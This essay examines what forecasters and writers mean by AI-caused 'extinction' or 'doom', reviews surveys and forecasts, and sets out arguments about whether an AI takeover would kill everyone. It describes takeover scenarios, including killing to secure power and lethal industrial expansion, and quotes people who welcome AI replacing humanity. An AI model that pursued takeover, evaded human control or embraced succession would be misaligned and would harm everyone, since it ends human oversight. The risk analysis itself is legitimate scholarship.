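| Coxon, 2026 | AI kills "us all" | "Could" | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Within a decade |
| Marks, 2026 | Human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "Could" | Possibly in the next few years |
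| Christiano, 2026 | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | Expects the loss of control if alignment does not improve | Sees a meaningful risk in the very near term |
| Hinton, 2026 | Human extinction | About 10% | No date in the quoted remark |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | No date in the quoted remark |

Yudkowsky, Coxon and Hubinger plainly mean that AI would kill people who are alive now or will be alive when it happens. Hinton's "extinction" most naturally means the same, though he did not spell it out in that remark. Marks and Christiano are talking about disasters that happen to people too, but their words allow for survivors. Amodei's phrase is too vague to classify.

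Lambert draws a similar distinction. He thinks Hubinger was wrong about the risk but clear about what he meant by it, whereas people who talk about "existential risks" often mean very different things. Speakers can avoid this problem by saying "kill all humans", which is much more specific than "cause extinction" and hardly longer.

These statements count against Torres's claim in Salon, as applied to the people who spoke most directly. When Yudkowsky writes that children will die, he means what most readers would think he means. But Torres was also asking which futures these people would count as humanity surviving, and they can warn about being killed without saying. For example, Hubinger could believe everything in his post and either welcome or dread a future in which nobody is killed, everyone uploads, and no *Homo sapiens* remain.

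## What did surveys and forecasts of extinction ask?

Many of the survey figures that people quote as the chance of extinction come from questions that grouped extinction with other outcomes. These figures seem to represent a whole field, which no single speaker's estimate can, but they don't give the chance of extinction alone.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Of those who answered, 59 agreed to make their answers public. These answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

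This question combines two outcomes, and it doesn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would also count. Respondents' comments reveal differences that the single figure doesn't show. One put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another found disempowerment hard to define, and wondered how much control most of us have over our time even today. The 25% also comes from people who already work on these dangers, and they are likely to rate them higher than other experts do.

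### Extinction or disempowerment

A month later, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him on stage. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asking how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

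These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so their answers are weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. Kestin and Soares also measured the talk's effect with an odd question. The book argues that everyone would die, but someone could answer "above 95%" while expecting nobody to be killed.

They also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After the talk, 96% agreed. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. All three groups saw the same wording.

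The Harvard question about probability comes from a much larger survey that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues took part. Each received one of three versions of the question at random. The survey also included a more general question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

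| Event in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence, if it exists, turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

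No row gives a figure for extinction alone. The last row mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad result. The survey paper notes that the answers to all four questions are close, and suggests that most people who chose "extremely bad" had extinction or severe disempowerment in mind. That may be right, but the answers don't show which of the two they meant.

The median answer in the second row is twice the one in the first, but the event in the second row can't be more likely, because losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a disaster. AI Impacts assigned the two versions of the question to respondents at random, so the wording probably explains the difference. Perhaps a disaster seems more likely once someone has suggested how it might happen.

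Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed the question. The survey paper itself gives some reason to worry about framing, since it cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of very unlikely events.

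There is less support for another common suspicion, that worried researchers were more willing to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that the invitation did not mention risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%.

Grace is careful to describe the result as a 5% chance of "extinction or similar", but the survey paper presents the answers under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" Journalists followed the heading's wording. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* described the 5% as the chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The version of the question that mentioned control had a median answer of 10%, and none of the versions was only about extinction.

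Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London later surveyed over 4,000 researchers and found that they were not concerned about it. This seems to conflict with the AI Impacts results but need not, because people who give the same estimate can differ in how much it worries them. Someone can put the chance of a disaster at 5% and still worry more about other things, while a person who thinks 5% is intolerable would report great concern.

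### Forecasts that count deaths

People who run forecasting tournaments need events that a judge could check, so they tend to define them by the number of deaths. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

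Hadshar and the institute's write-up of the AI forecasts defines extinction as AI wiping out humanity or reducing the world's population below 5,000. It defines catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. The superforecasters' median forecasts for the period up to 2100 were 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe. The AI experts' medians were 3% and 12%.

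The threshold of 5,000 makes this definition of extinction slightly broader than the death of every human, but much narrower than what the AI Impacts question covers. If AI ruled forever over a million captives, that would count as severe disempowerment but not as extinction. Hadshar compares Ord's 10% estimate for AI with the superforecasters' 0.38%, but warns in a note that Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which is strictly broader than extinction, and has a later end date. Much of the gap could still be real disagreement, but we can't tell how much from the two numbers.

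The tournament's figures also predate the release of ChatGPT. When the institute later checked the resolved questions, it found that everyone had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the example of MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. The experts had given the result that AI achieved a 21.4% probability, and the superforecasters had given it 9.3%. These errors are a reason to give the 0.38% estimate less weight, though people who misjudged test scores may still be right about the risk of extinction.

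The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public questioned in May and June 2026. The institute again asked about the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period, and told forecasters to assume a particular speed of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

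These percentages are not chances of extinction, because a disaster that killed 800 million people and left over seven billion alive would nearly reach the threshold. A takeover that killed no one would not count. So a 10% answer to this question and a 10% answer to AI Impacts describe overlapping events, each including outcomes that the other excludes.

### The study that asked about both

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters, and had them argue for eight weeks. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines this as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. At the end, the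 worried group's median forecast was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

Most of the other definitions include too much, but this one leaves out a future in which AI holds all the power, the economy booms and plenty of humans survive. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, commented that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had wanted to stay closer to Ord's definition but could not find a satisfactory way to judge whether a dystopia was unrecoverable.

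Participants also answered a longer list of questions, which comes closest to separating death from loss of power. The worried group's medians for extinction by 2100 were 12% if AI caused it deliberately, 3% if AI caused it by accident and 0.5% if humans misused AI. The sceptics gave at most 0.03% to any of these. In a separate question, participants estimated when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

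The displacement question can't supply the missing half of the AI Impacts figure, because participants gave a date rather than a probability and some did not consider displacement bad. For example, humans might hand over decisions to AI advisers that served them well.

The definition of an outcome can strongly affect how large a dispute appears. Rosenberg and colleagues combined extinction with two milder outcomes: AI halving the population, and AI lowering average well-being below 4 out of 10. The two sides' median forecasts for at least one of the three happening by 2100 were 35% and 7.6%, a much smaller relative gap than the 20% and 0.12% for extinction alone. Over the next thousand years, the medians were fairly close, at 40% and 30%.

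### From a combined figure to literal extinction

Suppose, as an illustration, that someone gives 25% to "extinction or permanent disempowerment" and thinks that a quarter of such cases would kill everyone. Their probability of literal extinction is then

0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625,

or about 6%. The remaining 19% or so is for futures in which people survive without power.

The same conversion can give the wrong result for the summit's median, which is also 25%. The median is the middle answer, and the person who gave it may have an unusual view of how many cases are deadly. If everyone converts their own figure, the order of the answers can change and someone else's can end up in the middle. The table shows two invented groups of three people.

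| | Combined risk | Share of cases that kill everyone | Literal extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, Ann | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Group 1, Ben | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Group 1, Cat | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Group 2, Dev | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Group 2, Eva | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Group 2, Fay | 60% | 5% | 3% |

In both groups the median combined risk is 25% and the median share is a quarter, so multiplying the medians gives about 6% for each. The true median for extinction is 10% in the first group and 3% in the second. Multiplying means is also unreliable, unless people's combined figures are uncorrelated with their views on how deadly such cases are. The only reliable method is to ask each person both questions.

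For the same reason, we can't divide the tournament experts' 3% by their 12% and conclude that they expect a quarter of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, because the median expert may be different for each question.

### p(doom) as a measure

People often state their p(doom) without being given a written question, unlike survey respondents. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Different definitions of doom couldn't explain a gap that wide, though they might explain smaller ones.

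Writers who collect these numbers often lose track of which event each one refers to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes Wikipedia's list of p(doom) estimates as chances of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but its own footnote quotes Wikipedia's broader definition, "existentially catastrophic outcomes". It also lists Hinton at 50%, far above the 10% he gave in 2026 for extinction.

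*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) handles this better by quoting the speakers directly. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome at 20%. Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Neither phrase means that everyone dies, though the paper quotes both in arguing for a way to avoid extinction.

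A p(doom) also needs a date and a statement of its assumptions. Hadshar reports that superforecasters had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. After the 2022 tournament, they raised their figure to 1% when the institute told them to assume human-level AI by 2070. The second question didn't define extinction or restrict the cause to AI, so the assumption may not explain the whole increase. Unlike many estimates, Hubinger's specified both an event and a period.

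### What if people choose to change?

None of these wordings settles whether a future in which everyone freely uploads or becomes posthuman counts as extinction. Someone still has to decide whether an upload is one of the tournament's 5,000, even though that threshold looks more precise than the word "extinction". Counting deaths doesn't help much either, because people disagree about whether a person dies when the scan destroys their brain.

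The forecasters ran into this problem themselves. Some sceptics in the 2023 study thought humans and AI might gradually merge, an outcome that Rosenberg and colleagues say does not cleanly fit their criteria. At the 2026 summit, one respondent decided not to count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another made an exception for deliberately handing power to a successor species that kept many of our values. Someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to continue might have counted both futures as the outcome the question was about.

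## Would an AI takeover kill everyone?

The chance of literal extinction depends partly on how likely an AI takeover would be to kill everyone. Estimates vary widely, even among people who take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts the chance that a takeover would kill everyone at about 25%. Christiano has put the chance of a takeover involving billions of deaths at around 50%, which could still leave survivors.

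They agree on most of the physics but disagree mainly about whether an AI that had seized power would care about humans even very slightly.

### What an indifferent AI would do

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) assumes that the AI is completely indifferent to people and has goals it can achieve better or faster with more resources. This is true of most ambitious goals, whether the AI wants to make paperclips or find mathematical proofs.

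The AI therefore expands its industry, which needs energy. It can get some by burning living things. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. The Sun is a much larger source. If the AI surrounds it with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth freezes and everyone dies, even if the AI never touches a human body. The AI can use both sources. It also has reason to hurry, because the universe is expanding and a late start puts some galaxies out of reach forever.

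Earth could become uninhabitable long before the AI enclosed the Sun. Christiano, replying to Soares, thought it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would ruin the climate. Waste heat alone could do this. Civilisation now uses about 18 trillion watts, and Earth receives roughly 10,000 times as much from the Sun. Suppose the AI's industry grew until its fusion plants released as much heat on Earth as sunlight does. The planet would then have to radiate twice as much heat to stay in balance. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so that temperature would rise by a factor of

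2<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 1.19,

which means about 50°C of warming. If energy use doubled every year, this would take about 13 years.

Soares adds a second reason for the AI to kill people. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might threaten the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to get rid of humans than to watch them forever. A commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

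People often object that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares answers that the number of horses fell dramatically once we had cars, and that many of those left are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them too, but he says nobody knows how to build one.

The argument convincingly explains why an indifferent AI would kill us. As Soares stressed when commenters challenged him, he needs a separate argument to show that the AI would be indifferent.

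### The price of sparing humanity

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Keeping Earth livable might delay the AI's expansion by roughly a month, and if the expansion lasts ten billion years, that is less than a hundred-billionth of the total.

Greenblatt's figures are similar. He thinks that saving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared very little about us might therefore choose one of the options that use fewer resources, and the survivors would lose the Earth.

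Yudkowsky accepts that the price is tiny. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024), he works out what it would cost to leave a gap in a Dyson sphere so that sunlight still reached us. Earth's radius *r* is about 6.4 million metres and its distance *d* from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so the share of sunlight that Earth intercepts is

πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>,

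or less than a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't hand it over unless he wants to.

Christiano instead compares the AI to a society. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would pay far more than that for causes such as helping aliens or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. Both comparisons are fair, since Arnault won't pay for a goal that means nothing to him, but a mind with many concerns might spend resources on many small things. So the dispute depends on whether the AI would care about human survival.

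Even then, Greenblatt sees three ways in which slight concern might not be enough:

- The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seems very expensive.
- Several AIs might be racing to expand and unable to agree to slow down, so that any AI that stopped to protect humans would lose a large share of the resources.
- The AI might never get round to it. People and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work, and an AI might be too.

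### Would an AI care even slightly?

Christiano's main evidence is that humans care a little about weaker creatures. He thinks we would collectively spend more than a millionth of our resources on respecting what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs would care a million times less. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and to appear kind. The counterargument he finds most compelling is that evolution shaped our kindness while we were fairly stupid, whereas training continues as an AI becomes smarter and might remove its kindness if that interfered with performance.

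Soares doubts that humans care about other creatures in the way Christiano's argument requires. He suspects that if we met a primitive alien species, we would try to improve it rather than give it what it wanted. The exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI would likewise keep humans alive but warp them to suit itself.

He and Yudkowsky develop this argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI can care about people in many ways, few of which are good for us. For example, it might grant everybody's wishes until someone wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold us to the values of the 2020s forever, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes. They aren't predicting these outcomes, because they don't expect an AI to care about us even in these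 ways.

This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's slight concern, but a weaker reason to expect everyone to die, since people stuck with the values of the 2020s would still be alive. If most kinds of slight concern lead to something like this, a takeover would probably leave people living badly under AI rather than extinct.

A commenter on the forum copy of Redwood Research's notes on takeover deaths raised another objection. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a world with humans but like an extra galaxy far more, and a galaxy could be a billionth of the reachable universe.

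Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of what it has, however much that is. Most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, and he thought an AI could plausibly share this attitude. He conceded that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare us. The commenter still found Greenblatt's kind of caring unnatural for an AI produced by current training methods. No superintelligence exists yet to test either view, so this part of the debate depends heavily on intuition.

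### Could someone pay the AI to spare us?

An AI that didn't care about humans might still keep them alive if others offered it something in return. Humans probably couldn't offer enough themselves, because a superintelligence might get more from our sunlight than from anything we could make with it. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this assumes both countries go on existing.

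An AI that expects to meet aliens who like humans has a reason to keep a few of us, or at least recordings of our brains, to sell to them. Some people in this debate also believe in *acausal trade*, in which parties who can never communicate cooperate by predicting what the others will do. For example, Christiano suggests that humans who had kept control of their AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really had taken over might then spare people in case it was in such a simulation.

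Soares calls one version of this idea "mumbojumbo", but finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He does not confidently rule out "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer or an alien zoo". He left these possibilities out of his post because people who ask why an AI would kill us are usually wondering why it wouldn't leave us alone.

One commenter on Redwood Research's copy of the notes gave a 1% chance that an AI would get a suitable concern for humans from its training, a 1% chance that it would spare us through acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and a 5–10% chance that it would spare us because of aliens. The commenter put the total chance of an AI caring "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%, while Greenblatt puts it at 85%.

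### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt published his estimate in 2025, in what he called "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He starts with industrial expansion. If there is an 85% chance that the AI has some small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough, then the chance that humans are spared is

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70%. He raises this a little because the AI might care a lot, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

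The sceptical commenter puts the chance of even slight concern at 15% rather than 85%. With that figure, the same calculation gives 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, so humans would be spared in only 12% of takeovers, before allowing for AIs that don't want to expand quickly.

Greenblatt then considers two other causes of death. An AI might actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in its training. It might also kill people to take or keep power.

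| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AI that wants to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | About 25% of people die on average |

The figures in the middle column add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. Strictly, they shouldn't be added, because that double-counts cases in which more than one cause would be enough to wipe out humanity. If the causes are independent, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.

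In the 75% of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%,

which he gives as around 50%. This is an average over very different futures, so it doesn't mean that he expects half of humanity to die and half to live. It also applies only if AI takes over.

His estimates have changed over time. In the comments on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die in that case, which implies about a 33% chance that a takeover would cause extinction. He later cut the 50% to 20%, which limited his chance of extinction to at most 20%. The 2025 figure is between the two. These are personal estimates, not measurements, but they show that a person can be very worried about takeover and still think that most takeovers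 would leave survivors.

### Killing to gain power

Greenblatt's 5% estimate for extinction through the takeover itself may be his most disputed number. A commenter on the forum copy thought this was by far the most plausible way for everyone to die. The commenter argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about sabotage or a rival AI, and could remove both dangers by killing everyone as soon as it had enough robots to manage without us.

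Greenblatt compared a takeover to a coup, which often involves little bloodshed. Other commenters replied that coup leaders want people to rule over and goods to sell abroad, while an AI might need neither. That weakens the comparison, but he also made a better argument, that an AI slowly gaining power may do best by avoiding violence. Mass killing would provoke a stronger response while humans could still resist, and once they no longer could, killing them might not be useful.

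Christiano worries more about conflict between AIs. Expanding a few days faster hardly benefits AIs as a group, but it could decide which of them wins a war, so they might grab resources that people need to live. In 2023 he thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of a single AI being wholly indifferent to us.

Another response to Greenblatt predicts that a takeover would tend to kill either nearly everyone or almost no one, with about 89% of people dying on average. It argues that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, and the AI would then have to exterminate them or lose. Armies, hospitals and power grids also limit deaths until they collapse, after which deaths can rise very quickly. But the first argument assumes that people could still fight effectively when the oceans boiled. If the takeover were already complete by then,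 their resistance might be no more than a nuisance.

### What counts as dying?

Greenblatt's definition of death is broader than the medical one. It includes changing people without their informed consent, if they would consider the change as bad as death or if it turned them into extremely different people. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to make them approve of it, he would count them all as dead. He counts people uploaded by an AI as dead only if it happened against their will and they would still object after thinking it over.

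He defines extinction as every human being dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He doesn't count cases where people make an informed choice to stop existing or to turn themselves into "very inhuman beings". His definition differs from Torres's terminal extinction, which depends only on whether any *Homo sapiens* remain.

| What happens after a takeover | Extinction for Greenblatt? | Terminal extinction for Torres? |
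|---|---|---|
| The AI rewires everyone's brain against their will | Yes | No, if they are still *Homo sapiens* |
| The AI uploads everyone by force and no biological humans remain | Yes, if they would object on reflection | Yes |
| Everyone freely chooses to become an upload or posthuman | No | Yes |
| The AI lets people live out their lives but prevents all births | Apparently yes | Yes |

In the last case, an AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan but ends human civilisation afterwards. In 2023 he said he would not count this as killing, but his 2025 definition seems to count it as extinction, because everyone would be dead within 300 years.

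Soares also counts some kinds of alteration as death. If an AI replaced us with an improved imitation of humanity, he would not say it had spared us. Agreeing on definitions would not settle his dispute with Greenblatt, because they make different predictions about what an AI would do.

### How hard is it to kill every last human?

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on national security, studied whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside what it would want. Their starting hypothesis, Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread.

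The researchers concluded that killing everyone would be very hard, though not impossible. Even a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They did not think AI could cause extinction by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems required, get people to help it while hiding its plans, and keep running once there were no humans to maintain it.

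The study usefully separates extinction from lesser catastrophes, but it assumes that the AI works through dangers people already understand. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, objects that a superintelligence wouldn't have to limit itself to those dangers. A commenter answered that RAND had limited its scope on purpose, and that its critics should offer a concrete example. That request is reasonable but hard to meet if the worry is about technology that humans haven't invented.

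The Observatory's better objection is that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that won control in a similar way would have as long as it liked to kill the survivors.

RAND's finding about accidents also has little bearing on the argument from indifference. An AI with enormous industrial power and no reason to stop could heat the planet by 50°C without having extinction as a goal. RAND's results are more relevant to an earlier period, when a weaker AI might try to kill everyone because humans could still defeat it.

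### "Kill literally everyone"

If a takeover might leave survivors, people who warn that AI will "kill everyone" may be overstating their case. A commenter made this complaint to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, after he wrote that "we doomers" were unhappy about AI killing all humans. The commenter said that people should not use such language unless they were confident that a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone, and also disliked "notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name for work on AI safety. Someone trying to stop Vladimir Putin from gaining power wouldn't say they were stopping him from killing everyone in America, even if they thought he might kill millions.

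Byrnes changed his sentence to say that doomers were unhappy about the *possibility* of AI killing all humans. He also agreed that he should consider whether his estimate for extinction was much lower than his estimate for takeover. When he searched his own writing, he found that he nearly always used "extinction" in vague statements, such as that the risk was serious, and hardly ever gave it a probability. Byrnes may not be unusual, since a writer can use the word for years without having to decide how many people would die.

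A commenter on Soares's post complained more harshly that Soares cares very much about who controls distant galaxies, while most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. If he told people without good grounds that they would almost certainly die, he would be frightening them into supporting his priority. The commenter compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill all of humanity.

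Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said that, as far as he could tell, every plausible future after such a takeover involved something he would squarely call death, even if aliens later revived some of the dead. I find no sign that he was insincere, but he admitted in the same discussion that he didn't think much about these questions, because he cared mainly about the long-term future of the universe. People who are mainly worried about staying alive therefore have reason to want more evidence than his confidence.

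The ambiguity of "doom" also makes people argue past each other, as Vladimir Nesov complains in *Levels of Doom* (2025). If AIs cared just enough to keep some humans alive, many of Yudkowsky's arguments would still work, but their conclusion would be disempowerment rather than extinction. Showing that an AI would probably spare us doesn't show that we would keep control of our future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that current AI development is likely to lead to permanent disempowerment, with people living well on a very small share of the available resources.

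Nesov also warns that people who fear extinction may fall back on the safer claim that AI could disempower us, and assume that everyone will find this just as alarming. But many people already feel that they have little power and are fairly content, so disempowerment may not alarm them as much. He therefore wants "notkilleveryoneism" to keep referring only to extinction.

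## Who says openly that humanity could be replaced?

Yudkowsky, Greenblatt and Christiano disagree about how many people an AI takeover would kill, but all three want to prevent one. Some engineers and company founders would accept machines replacing humanity, and a few look forward to it. Torres thinks that many people who warn about extinction are closer to this group's views than they seem.

Some people who say openly that humanity could be replaced think this would be good and that we should help it along. Some would accept it only if the successors had valuable qualities, such as consciousness. Others think it is inevitable and that we should prepare for it instead of fighting it. One person can hold more than one of these views, but they lead to different behaviour. Someone who sees replacement as good has a reason to speed it up, while someone who sets conditions has a reason to stop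 any AI that doesn't meet them.

### Replacement as progress

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed replacement as early as the 1980s. He wrote that he "cheerfully" expected this to be the human race's last century, and offered to "help the process along" (quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*). He expected machines to take over their own design and construction, and then to no longer need the human society that had produced them. He hoped that we would "take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*).

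Moravec also expected human minds to move into machines, so he thought humans would be transformed as well as replaced. Some people alive at the time might take part in that change.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, seems to share Moravec's optimism, but the evidence comes from other people's memories. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Page argued with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In Tegmark's account, Page thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if we did not try to stop or enslave digital minds.

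Musk told his side again in a December 2026 interview, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) gives in Chinese translation. He says he told Page that the future must include humans, not only machine consciousness, and that Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours their own species. Musk says he asked which side Page was on, and that the exchange finally led him to help found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

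Musk has an interest in telling this story because it presents him as humanity's defender against a business rival. But Tegmark also remembers the accusation of speciesism, so it probably happened. It is less clear what Page wanted to happen to people. Someone can believe that digital minds are a desirable next step and deserve freedom without wanting humans to die out. Page's reported words put him among those who think succession would be good, but they don't show that he would welcome extinction.

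### Replacement on conditions

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who researches the AI market, has organised symposiums on what he calls a "worthy successor", including one in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025 and another in New York that September. He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself" (WIRED, quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society).

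This definition is about who decides the future, and humans could in principle live on under a worthy successor. Faggella's New York talk went further, as described by Sigal Samuel, who attended, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that humanity carries like a torch. He asked, if AI could carry the flame much further, and have blissful experiences and forms of value we can't imagine, shouldn't we let it? He thought it silly to tie our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes".

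Faggella accepts humanity's replacement if its successor is worthy, and an AI that only made paperclips would hardly be worthy. He could oppose the launch of such a system as firmly as Yudkowsky, with whom he has discussed these questions. But he does want people to build a worthy successor.

Samuel objects that value is always value *to* someone. She argues that we are valuable to ourselves, and that there is no cosmic point of view from which a better species could outrank us. Faggella's argument needs such a point of view, or at least a reason why people should give up their own future for experiences that others will have. Some philosophers have tried to supply one, including Derek Shiller, who argues that we should engineer our own extinction if artificial beings could have better lives.

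The blogger Scott Alexander is more hesitant. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. He thinks current AIs may lack consciousness because nothing in them resembles the brain waves that seem linked to it in humans. Millions of copies of a model like GPT are already running, but a society of them might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Even an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would study physics to build better machines, but it would have no such reason to make music.

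Setting conditions like these is different from asking for replacement, because a person can say which successors would make the end of *Homo sapiens* less bad and still do everything possible to prevent it.

Guillaume Verdon sets much looser conditions. The physicist founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. In 2022 someone asked him whether preserving "the light of consciousness" required that consciousness to be human. He agreed that it did not and said he was personally working on moving it to inorganic matter. He also doubts that humans are suited to life in space, so he expects "some other form of life" to settle the stars.

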